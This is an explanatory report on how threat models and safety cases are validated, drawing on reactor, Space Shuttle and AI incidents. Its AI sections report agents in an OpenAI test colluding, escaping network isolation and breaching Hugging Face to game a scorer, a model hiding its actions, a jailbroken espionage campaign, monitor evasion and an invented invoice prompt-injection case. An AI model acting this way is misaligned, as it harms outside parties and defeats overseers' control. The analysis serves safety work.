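| What mainly stops attackers | Result that would support this view | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Novices succeed much more often once the AI's advice is correct | They fail just as often with correct advice |
| Lack of hands-on skill | Novices with a correct plan still fail at the bench | Novices with AI do about as well as trained staff |
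| Lack of materials | Testers who order harmless substitutes can't get past suppliers' checks | They obtain them easily |
| Lack of intent | Many people have the skill and materials, but hardly anyone tries | Investigators find many serious attempts that failed for other reasons |

Researchers could separate the first two by adding a group of novices to the laboratory trial who get a correct written plan, checked by specialists, but no AI. If this group did no better than the internet group, lack of knowledge would not be what held novices back on those tasks. If it did much better and the AI group did not, the AI's advice would be at fault, and a more accurate model might remove the barrier. If the AI group did better than the written-plan group, AI would be supplying something beyond instructions, such as help working out what went wrong. That would be the strongest evidence against the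 idea that only practice can teach hands-on skill.

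## How earlier threat models fared once incidents came

No AI-assisted biological attack is known, so the threat model of the novice and the chatbot can't be checked against a real case. But some other systems have threat models written before any incidents were recorded, and have had incidents since, so we can compare those models with what happened.

When harm occurs, the threat model may have omitted the scenario, relied on a false assumption about it, or given it the wrong probability. Analysts who know which error occurred can decide whether to search for more scenarios, test more assumptions or collect better data.

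### Predicting a meltdown

In the early 1970s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. About 50 commercial plants were running and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so analysts had no accidents to count. The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk without them. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling", since a modern reactor has thousands of safety components.

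The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. The analysts drew event trees, which start from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail, from data on components, maintenance and operators' mistakes. This let them calculate a probability for an accident that nobody had seen.

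The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of about five in either direction, which for core melts would mean a range from once in 4,000 years to once in 100,000. The operating record contributed little to this estimate, because plants of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above about one meltdown in 67 reactor-years.

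The study's executive summary said that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor striking a US population center. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but said the analysts were unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the total.

In 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, summarised the group's findings in a statement to Congress. The group praised the method and considered the study the most complete picture of accident probabilities available, but it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It found the error ranges "greatly understated", and blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the lack of a way to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that the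 study's staff had evaded or failed to acknowledge some valid criticisms.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more willing to say whether the numbers were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that they were most likely too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. That would put core melts at no more than about one per 5,000 reactor-years.

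In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still allowed staff to use the study to compare accidents where the data were good enough.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. According to the President's Commission that investigated, the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone to the valve. The operators' training had not prepared them for this, and their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident in which part of the core melted.

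The 1975 threat model included the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's short history of the report, that the analysts had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Pigford, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, likewise writes in his *Supplemental View* that people had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand.

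The accident at Three Mile Island had been predicted, but the people who could have used the prediction had other priorities. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given its strategy for licensing reactors. A threat model that contains the right scenario may not prevent an accident if nobody trains the operators for it or changes the control room.

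The commission went further and, as quoted in Physics Today, called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable" given all the deficiencies it had found. These included a failure to learn from previous incidents. That may be right, but the commission reached this conclusion after studying the one plant where the accident had happened.

The study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years is harder to judge. If an average of 60 plants were running between the study's publication and the accident, they accumulated about 200 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1% under the study's estimate, and about 5% at the pessimistic end of its range, one in 4,000. In 1979 the estimate therefore looked much too low, and the error range too narrow, as Lewis's group had said.

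The longer record fits the study better. US plants have run for very roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a second meltdown. One meltdown in about 4,700 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates from about one in 850 to one in 190,000 per reactor-year, and the 1975 estimate falls inside that interval. But plants and training changed after the accident, so the later years partly test safer reactors than the ones in the study. After half a century, the record is still not enough to settle the disagreement between Lewis's group and EPRI.

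The study's prediction for one later step was too pessimistic. It predicted that a molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor, but at Three Mile Island the steel vessel held and little radioactivity escaped. The study also predicted that the most likely meltdown would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million in property damage, but that figure excluded damage to the plant itself. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, so an owner who took the study as a full account of the possible losses would have missed the largest one.

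Wellock says the accident brought risk analysis back into favour because the investigating commissions called for more of it. The NRC used it for design and inspection priorities, and later in the NUREG-1150 study, instead of trying to prove that reactors were safer than other technologies.

### Checking predictions of human error

Operators' mistakes are among the hardest parts of a threat model to quantify, and few plants have the records to check the estimates. Where records existed, analysts compared 1990s predictions of human error with the accident frequencies observed since, and the results partly supported the prediction method.

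The error data that analysts now use did not exist in the 1990s, so they could not validate the original calculations of accident frequency. Instead, they put the new data into the old calculations and derived new frequencies. This weaker check can show that the calculations combine their inputs sensibly, but not that an analyst in the 1990s could have predicted the accidents. An assessor can make a cleaner test possible by saving the inputs and the date along with the results.

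### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

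The two figures rested on different evidence. A safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, or about one in 24, and thought that special care might reduce this to around one in 100. NASA's managers argued that past rockets were a poor guide because NASA had built the Shuttle to a higher standard, since it carried people. The disagreement was over whether another system's record applied to the Shuttle, and that record turned out to be much more useful than the managers' argument for ignoring it.

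NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry in 2003 because foam had damaged its wing during launch. If the risk had been one in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. If it had been one in 100,000, as managers had estimated, the chance would have been about one in a million. The managers' estimate was wrong, because bad luck can't reasonably explain a result that unlikely.

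Engineers knew about the weaknesses that led to the Challenger and Columbia accidents before either happened. They had found damage to the seals in the booster joints after earlier flights, and foam had often struck earlier Shuttles. But those Shuttles had returned safely, so managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, using precursors of an accident as evidence of safety. Partial erosion of a seal was not evidence of a safety margin, because the designers did not intend the seals to erode at all.

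The early flights also looked safer than they were. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts went back over the risk and estimated that it had been about one in nine on each of the first nine flights. At that rate, the chance of completing all nine safely was:

(8/9)⁹ ≈ 0.35

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only risks above about one in eight per flight, so it was not good evidence against a risk of one in nine.

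NASA's later estimate is not an independent check on the earlier ones, because its analysts knew how both Shuttles had been lost and could include those causes. If the later estimate is roughly right, the engineers' figure of one in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights, although it fits the programme as a whole.

### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions. The hackers had split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and claimed to be testing security for a legitimate company.

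Anthropic had anticipated this kind of scenario in its safety policy, which listed the orchestration of extensive network intrusions among the cyber capabilities that needed investigation. But the policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so no test result in that area would automatically have required stronger safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic had also described a precursor, in which a criminal used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

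The campaign called into question the common assumption that a human attacker carries the results of each phase of an attack into the next. Google DeepMind's cost estimates, published earlier that year, treated each phase separately, which is sensible under that assumption. In the campaign, the AI did much of this work itself. AISI's simulated attacks provided controlled evidence on the same point, but not until five months after Anthropic's report.

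One weakness of the case as a test of threat models is that Anthropic published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its estimate of how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its results. The campaign therefore undermined the assumption that people must direct every step, but it did not show that people were unnecessary.

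### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI has published a technical report on the breach, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and why.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the scenario. It ran the test in an isolated environment, and its technical report says the controls there were meant to address unauthorised network activity, among other risks. The agents still reached the internet, found other people's already public passwords and access keys, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

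The two reports, together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reveal several assumptions behind the controls. Most of them had already failed on a smaller scale:

| Assumption | What happened in July | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working on separate tasks cannot communicate | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Agents began leaving notes for one another in May |
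| Network controls keep the agents off the internet | Agents got out through a service they all shared | Agents did this in late May as well |
| An agent with an impossible task will fail it and stop | Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat | In early May, an agent that lacked a file it needed tried to get past the network controls |
| Staff will recognise an escape and stop it | OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face breach ended | On 27 June, staff linked an alert to the test, but the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
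| A research model that nobody will release needs less monitoring | Such a model did most of the damage | Cheating rose during its training, but OpenAI discovered this only afterwards |

The first two assumptions failed together because agents used the same service to pass messages and to reach the internet. Like the cooling systems at Browns Ferry, the barriers looked separate but shared a weakness.

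OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focused mainly on what people might do with a released model. It required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, which OpenAI had not yet assigned to any model for cybersecurity. The model that drove the attack, however, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A framework with this focus can easily leave out what an unreleased model might do during a test.

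Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the escaped model in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore used its estimates of capability to decide where to look for evidence, so underestimating a model made the company less likely to discover the error.

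OpenAI acted on some of the warning signs, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the episode as a failure to notice and act on several. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and the security team found that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. The team took the service offline, removed the shared password from new work and closed the known routes. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes.

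The team had fixed a flaw in the software but had not questioned the assumption that separate agents would stay separate. In late May, another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize the significance of this. If the company had kept an assumption register, the May observation would have been a reason to mark two entries as false and review every test that depended on them.

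### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals. This combination looks less unusual in light of the company's own figures. The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had communicated this way before, and developers usually want agents to be persistent. Agents in AISI's tests had also overstepped their tasks.

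The number of agents also matters. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these experiments. If each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of setting up a message board that others could find, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would do so is about 86%. A safety test of a few hundred agents, each run separately, would probably have found nothing.

The investigators describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents already had a working answer but believed the scorer would reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

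The difference affects which precaution to strengthen. If agents wanted only the answers, keeping the answers off every system they could reach would remove the temptation. If they were trying to defeat the scorer, they might attack anything that held information about it, and it would be better to give them an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

METR's account is the more independent, but it has limits. Its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mostly at one week in July, and earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

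### Who saw it coming?

The clearest forerunner was in OpenAI's September 2024 system card for the o1 model. In one hacking test, the target had failed to start, so the model could not complete the task as intended. The model found a mistake in the test system's setup and used it to get the answer. Nothing outside the test was harmed, but the case already combined an impossible task, weak isolation and a model that kept looking for another way to get the answer.

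Researchers outside OpenAI had considered other parts of the scenario. In December 2023, Redwood Research published methods for using a model that might be working against its developers, and allowed for possible collusion between copies of the model. Mylius's STPA example, published in 2025, included staff who detect an agent's wrongdoing but, under pressure to finish the work, delay shutting it down. OpenAI's staff also let a suspicious run continue, although the company does not say that they were under similar pressure.

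OpenAI's framework had itself named long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, but only among its research categories, which did not trigger safeguards.

None of these sources described hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company to satisfy an imaginary rule. They identified components of such an attack, but somebody would have had to connect them. OpenAI's technical report now advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction or proceed one step at a time. That advice is sensible, but some of the earlier work had already dropped the assumption about human direction, so the incident mainly showed that the danger was now present.

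Readers can also easily give forecasters too much credit. People have published so many AI scenarios that, after almost any incident, a reader could find one that resembles it. To judge how well a group foresees harm, an assessor would need its complete list of scenarios, including those that have not happened, and would have to decide what counts as a match before looking at the incident.

### How far to generalise from failures

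In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who didn't know it. Incident investigators are prone to the same bias. An alert that let a test continue on 27 June looks like an obvious mistake now, but the staff on call did not know which of their alerts would matter.

To find out how informative the warning was, OpenAI would have to count similar signs that were not followed by a breach. It may be able to, since it has searched the records of millions of model runs for misbehaviour. If agents left notes for one another in 500 experiments and one ended in a breach, stopping every such experiment would have meant halting 499 that ended without one, though that might still be worthwhile. If agents left notes in only three experiments and one ended in a breach, ignoring the notes was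 a much worse decision. The NRC's precursor programme is valuable because it likewise records events at plants where no accident followed.

Investigations are also a biased sample, because they follow accidents. Suppose 10,000 plants each have a one in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, and the analysts at every plant have estimated this correctly. On average, there will be one accident a year. Investigators will find that the plant's analysts had called it extremely unlikely, and probably that somebody had missed a warning. They will not visit the other plants, where analysts made the same correct estimate and staff may have missed similar warnings.

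A single accident is weak evidence against a low risk estimate when the system is one of many similar ones and was chosen because it had the accident. The two Shuttle losses are stronger evidence because both came from one programme with a known number of flights. Three Mile Island is in between. It was one plant among dozens, but the study's prediction covered all of them, so it is fair to count them all when testing that prediction.

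Selection also hides threat models that were too pessimistic. If a plant prepares for a disaster that could never have happened, no commission investigates why. The 1975 analysts were too pessimistic about a molten core, but this was discovered only because a core melted. For AI, the laboratory trial of novices revealed excessive pessimism without an accident, by showing that most forecasters had overestimated both the novices and the models.

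In each of these cases, somebody had described at least part of the scenario before it happened. This is only limited evidence that wrong assumptions and ignored warnings are a bigger problem than missing scenarios, because investigators search old documents for signs that people should have known, and they tend to find them. The cases also involve industries and companies that wrote a lot down. If nobody had imagined a harm or analysed the system it occurred in, there would be no earlier threat model to compare it with, so it would not appear in a collection like this one.

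## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to proceed

An assessor may now have a list of scenarios, a register of tested assumptions, expert estimates, a red team's report and several evaluation scores. These can conflict, and somebody still has to decide whether the system may operate.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

A safety case presents the reasons for the decision on whether to proceed as an argument other people can check. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for an agent that drafts emails therefore doesn't cover the same agent once it can send them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest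 in them.

A safety case starts with one main claim, which its author divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one, control measures would stop it, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from inability depends mostly on capability evaluations, while an argument from control depends on design-level evidence and red teams.

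*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how many things have to hold at once. It concerns a system trained through debates, and a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has roughly reached an equilibrium, where neither debater would gain by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will stay below a set limit during use.
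4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The argument also depends on human judgements rewarding correct answers reliably enough. A developer who is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 81% confident that all four are true (0.95⁴). The developer needs a threat model to assess the fourth claim, because one mistake in a million answers might be harmless in a homework tutor but disastrous in a system that controls a valve.

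Safety engineers call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. Suppose the ammonia plant's safety case claims that the emergency valve will close after a leak, and cites 300 successful tests. One reviewer has heard that the valve stuck last week, which would contradict the claim. Another suspects that staff filled in the test log without running the tests. A third accepts the log but doubts that the valve would work after a departing truck pulled on it. More tests of the same kind might settle the second doubt but not the third.

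The author can answer a doubt with evidence, or a named manager can accept it and give a reason. Until one of these happens, the doubt stays open and the claim is unsupported. People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so it helps to ask others for doubts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) includes in its guidelines dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

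A safety case can address every recorded doubt and still omit an important scenario. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because people writing a safety case don't set out to identify scenarios comprehensively or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to feed into safety cases. A reviewer should therefore ask where the list of scenarios came from before examining how well the argument deals with them.

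### When the evidence shares an assumption

Suppose a red-team exercise, a capability evaluation and a simulated week of work all find nothing wrong with an AI agent. A safe agent would always pass, and a dangerous one would pass each test 10% of the time. An assessor who starts out thinking the agent is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and treats the tests as independent, ends up with a probability of danger of

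0.1³ / (0.1³ + 1) ≈ 0.001

But all three tests assume that the agent behaves as it would at work. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous agent would recognise the tests and pass them all, its chance of passing all three is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 0.201. The assessor should then be much less reassured:

| Tests passed | Probability of danger if the tests are independent | Probability of danger with the shared assumption |
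|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% |

The first test is useful, but the next 99 add very little. Testing the assumption itself would be better. If that reduced the 20% to 5%, three passes would lower the probability of danger to about 5%.

To find shared assumptions, the assessor can look in the assumption register for entries that several pieces of evidence depend on. One is often the assumption that the threat model is complete, because the experts, the red team and the evaluators may all have worked from the same list of scenarios.

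Several test scores can also come from the same source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. A second organisation's result is worth having because it may not match the first.

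Safeguards can share an assumption too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, which are meant to reduce dependence on any one layer. But if two monitors look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, both will miss an intention that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI separately evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is a way to test this assumption.

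### Doubt about the whole argument

A safety case may conclude that the risk of a disaster is one in a million, but that figure is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for including doubt about the argument in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, which used the Large Hadron Collider as an example:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

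Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000, which is 11 times the original estimate. Nine tenths of this figure comes from the chance of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would therefore hardly change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

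The two extra numbers are hard to choose. An assessor might base the 1% chance that the argument is flawed on how often reviewers have found serious flaws in similar arguments. The one in a thousand should be the risk the assessor would estimate without the argument, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that estimate would have been one in a million, a flaw in the argument makes no difference.

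Opponents could use the formula to block any project by claiming that its safety case might be flawed. They should have to give both numbers and their reasons, like anyone else. Even rough values help show whether the decision depends mainly on the calculation or on trust in the argument.

### An invented case: giving an agent access to payments

The following case and its figures are invented. A wholesaler wants an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and pay them. The directors must decide whether to give the agent access to the company's payment system. They will accept at most one unauthorised payment above $10,000 in ten years.

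The first threat model contains one scenario. A criminal emails a fake invoice with hidden instructions to replace a real supplier's bank details, and the agent obeys. A second AI model, which checks payments, misses the change. So does the clerk who releases the payments each morning, and the money goes to the criminal. The email log shows 24 fake invoices last year, and the security team guesses that the agent, the checking model and the clerk will fail 5%, 5% and 2% of the time:

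24 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0012 per year, or about once in 830 years

On these figures the directors could approve the agent immediately. Before they do, a reviewer tests the threat model.

To look for missing scenarios, the reviewer asks a fraud investigator and an accounts clerk to write separate lists before they see the security team's. Both list the fake invoice. The clerk adds a scenario that involves no criminal. At the end of the month the agent has to clear every invoice, but one is above its limit and nobody is available to approve it, so the agent splits the payment in two. Testers simulate 40 such month ends, and the agent does this in two of them. The company changes the payment system so that the limit applies to each supplier's daily total.

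The security team had also assumed that the barriers would fail independently. The reviewer discovers that the agent and the checking model are two copies of the same language model. A red team sends 60 fake invoices to a test copy of the system, and the agent obeys six. When the team passes those six to the checking model, it misses three. The security team's 5% had come from tests with ordinary fraud, which isn't designed to fool a language model. The clerk's manager then slips 20 false bank details into the morning list without warning, and the clerk misses six. With these results, the estimate becomes

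24 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.36 per year, or about once in three years

The samples are small, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower than the estimate. But it would have to be less than a third of the estimate to meet the directors' limit, and the directors have no good reason to expect that.

The number of fake invoices may also rise once criminals learn that an agent reads them. Three fraud specialists separately estimate 30, 40 and 200 a year. The first two rely on the same survey of frauds against human clerks, so the reviewer counts them as one source. The third has studied attacks on AI agents. Nobody can rule out 200, so the company uses that figure.

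The company then removes the agent's right to change bank details. A member of staff must now phone the supplier on a number already on file. IT records show that restrictions like this lapse about 1% of the time, usually after a software update. The reviewer gives the checking model no credit at all, which leaves

200 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.06 per year, or about once in 17 years

This meets the limit. However, an outside specialist thinks there is a 2% chance that the argument about access rights is wrong, for instance because the agent can reach the bank details through another program. In that case the restriction would stop nothing, and the rate would be six a year. The formula for doubt about an argument works for expected rates as well as probabilities:

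0.98 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 6 ≈ 0.18 per year, or about once in six years

The redesign is therefore not enough by itself. The directors approve a three-month trial in which the bank refuses any payment by the agent above $2,000 and any daily total above $10,000. The bank enforces these limits itself, so they don't depend on the agent or on the company's software. The reviewer records the state of the evidence:

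| Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal sends a fake invoice | 24 in last year's log; expert estimates of 30 to 200 | Criminals may adapt to the agent | More than 17 in a month, the rate that 200 a year implies |
| The agent obeys it | 6 of 60 red-team attempts worked | Criminals may be more skilled than the testers | Any success outside a test, or a new version of the model |
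| The agent can change bank details | Staff inspected its access rights; similar restrictions lapse 1% of the time | Another program may offer a way round | Any change to bank details without a recorded phone call |
| The checking model misses the change | It missed 3 of 6 | It shares the agent's weaknesses, so it gets no credit | The company replaces it with a different kind of check |
| The clerk misses it too | The clerk missed 6 of 20 planted errors | Month ends may be worse | More than 6 misses in a monthly repeat of the test |
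| The agent splits a large payment | 2 of 40 simulated month ends; the limit now covers daily totals | It may find another way round the limit | Any attempt to avoid an approval |
| Something nobody listed | Two separate searches; one new scenario | Both searchers know the company well | Any loss or near miss that fits no other row |

The last row is the main reason for the bank's limits. The limits would cap the loss from a scenario nobody thought of, provided the damage came through payments. They would not stop the agent from leaking suppliers' bank details, so the company needs a separate threat model for that.

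A trial with no incidents wouldn't justify removing the limits, either. A criminal may not bother with an account that pays out $2,000 at a time, or may wait until it pays out more. The company could raise the limits in stages and repeat the red-team test at each stage, offering the testers rewards that match what a criminal could steal.

### What to do when validation fails

The wholesaler redesigned the system, made cautious assumptions about attackers and the checking model, and limited its exposure. It could also have delayed the decision. AI developers used all four options in 2026 and often combined them.

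When a developer knows which safeguards a dangerous capability would require but can't tell whether a model has that capability, it can assume as a precaution that the model does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes an example from August 2026. OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company had not classified the model as Critical, but it tightened its controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them. About three and a half weeks later, it classified Astra as Critical. If it had waited for proof, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker controls.

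Anthropic had taken the same approach in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 cites the practice as an example of a safety margin. The approach puts the burden of proof on the people who say a capability is absent. Its drawbacks are that some safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary and that it doesn't help with a threat for which nobody has defined a capability or a safeguard.

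Limited exposure lets a developer gather evidence while less is at stake. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. This is sensible if problems also appear in smaller runs, but something like the July attack on Hugging Face might not appear in them.

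Redesign is the obvious choice when a test shows that an assumption is false. After the July attack, OpenAI added virtual machines and network barriers to isolate its models, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. But a redesigned system has a new threat model, which also needs validation. On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its network controls, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

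Delay is worthwhile if somebody uses the time to reduce the doubt. During a two-week pause in training models intended for release, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, had red teams attack them and expanded its monitoring. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Waiting longer wouldn't have fixed those faults, and OpenAI said it hoped to train the same base model further.

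These measures are expensive. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards added significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to choose the cheapest option, so it should decide in advance how it will respond to each test result.

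### What current rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. As Touzet and colleagues note, the code explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. It also asks for independent outsiders to evaluate models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators could test a model thoroughly without checking whether the developer's risk model lacks a scenario.

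OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its public summary of how it follows the Code and the framework that California's frontier AI law requires. OpenAI says it develops scenarios and threat models, then estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control. Its approach to a fourth area, harmful manipulation, is still at an early stage.

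OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. This resembles the last column of the wholesaler's table. If OpenAI has reason to believe the justification no longer holds for a model covered by the EU AI Act, it is to reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

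OpenAI's newer framework requires evaluations to test the scenarios the company has identified, but it doesn't require a separate test of whether those are the right scenarios. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input on a risk assessment but does not have to. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* also requires staff to judge the likelihood of severe harm using threat models that take safeguards into account. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group oversees that work.

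OpenAI's September paper goes further by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors. The guidelines call for audits, approval by senior leaders and a statement of the remaining risk.

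OpenAI's recommendations for safer training would validate some of the assumptions behind a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include repeated red-team attacks on isolated environments and checks on whether models recognise when they are being tested. But the recommendations cover only training, and OpenAI expects to revise them. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release.

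Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary too. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Risk Report documents the company's own assessment. Publishing one gives critics something to check but doesn't validate the threat model behind it. Semafor reported at the time that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

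OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower than that. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four organisations will carry out short projects. Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

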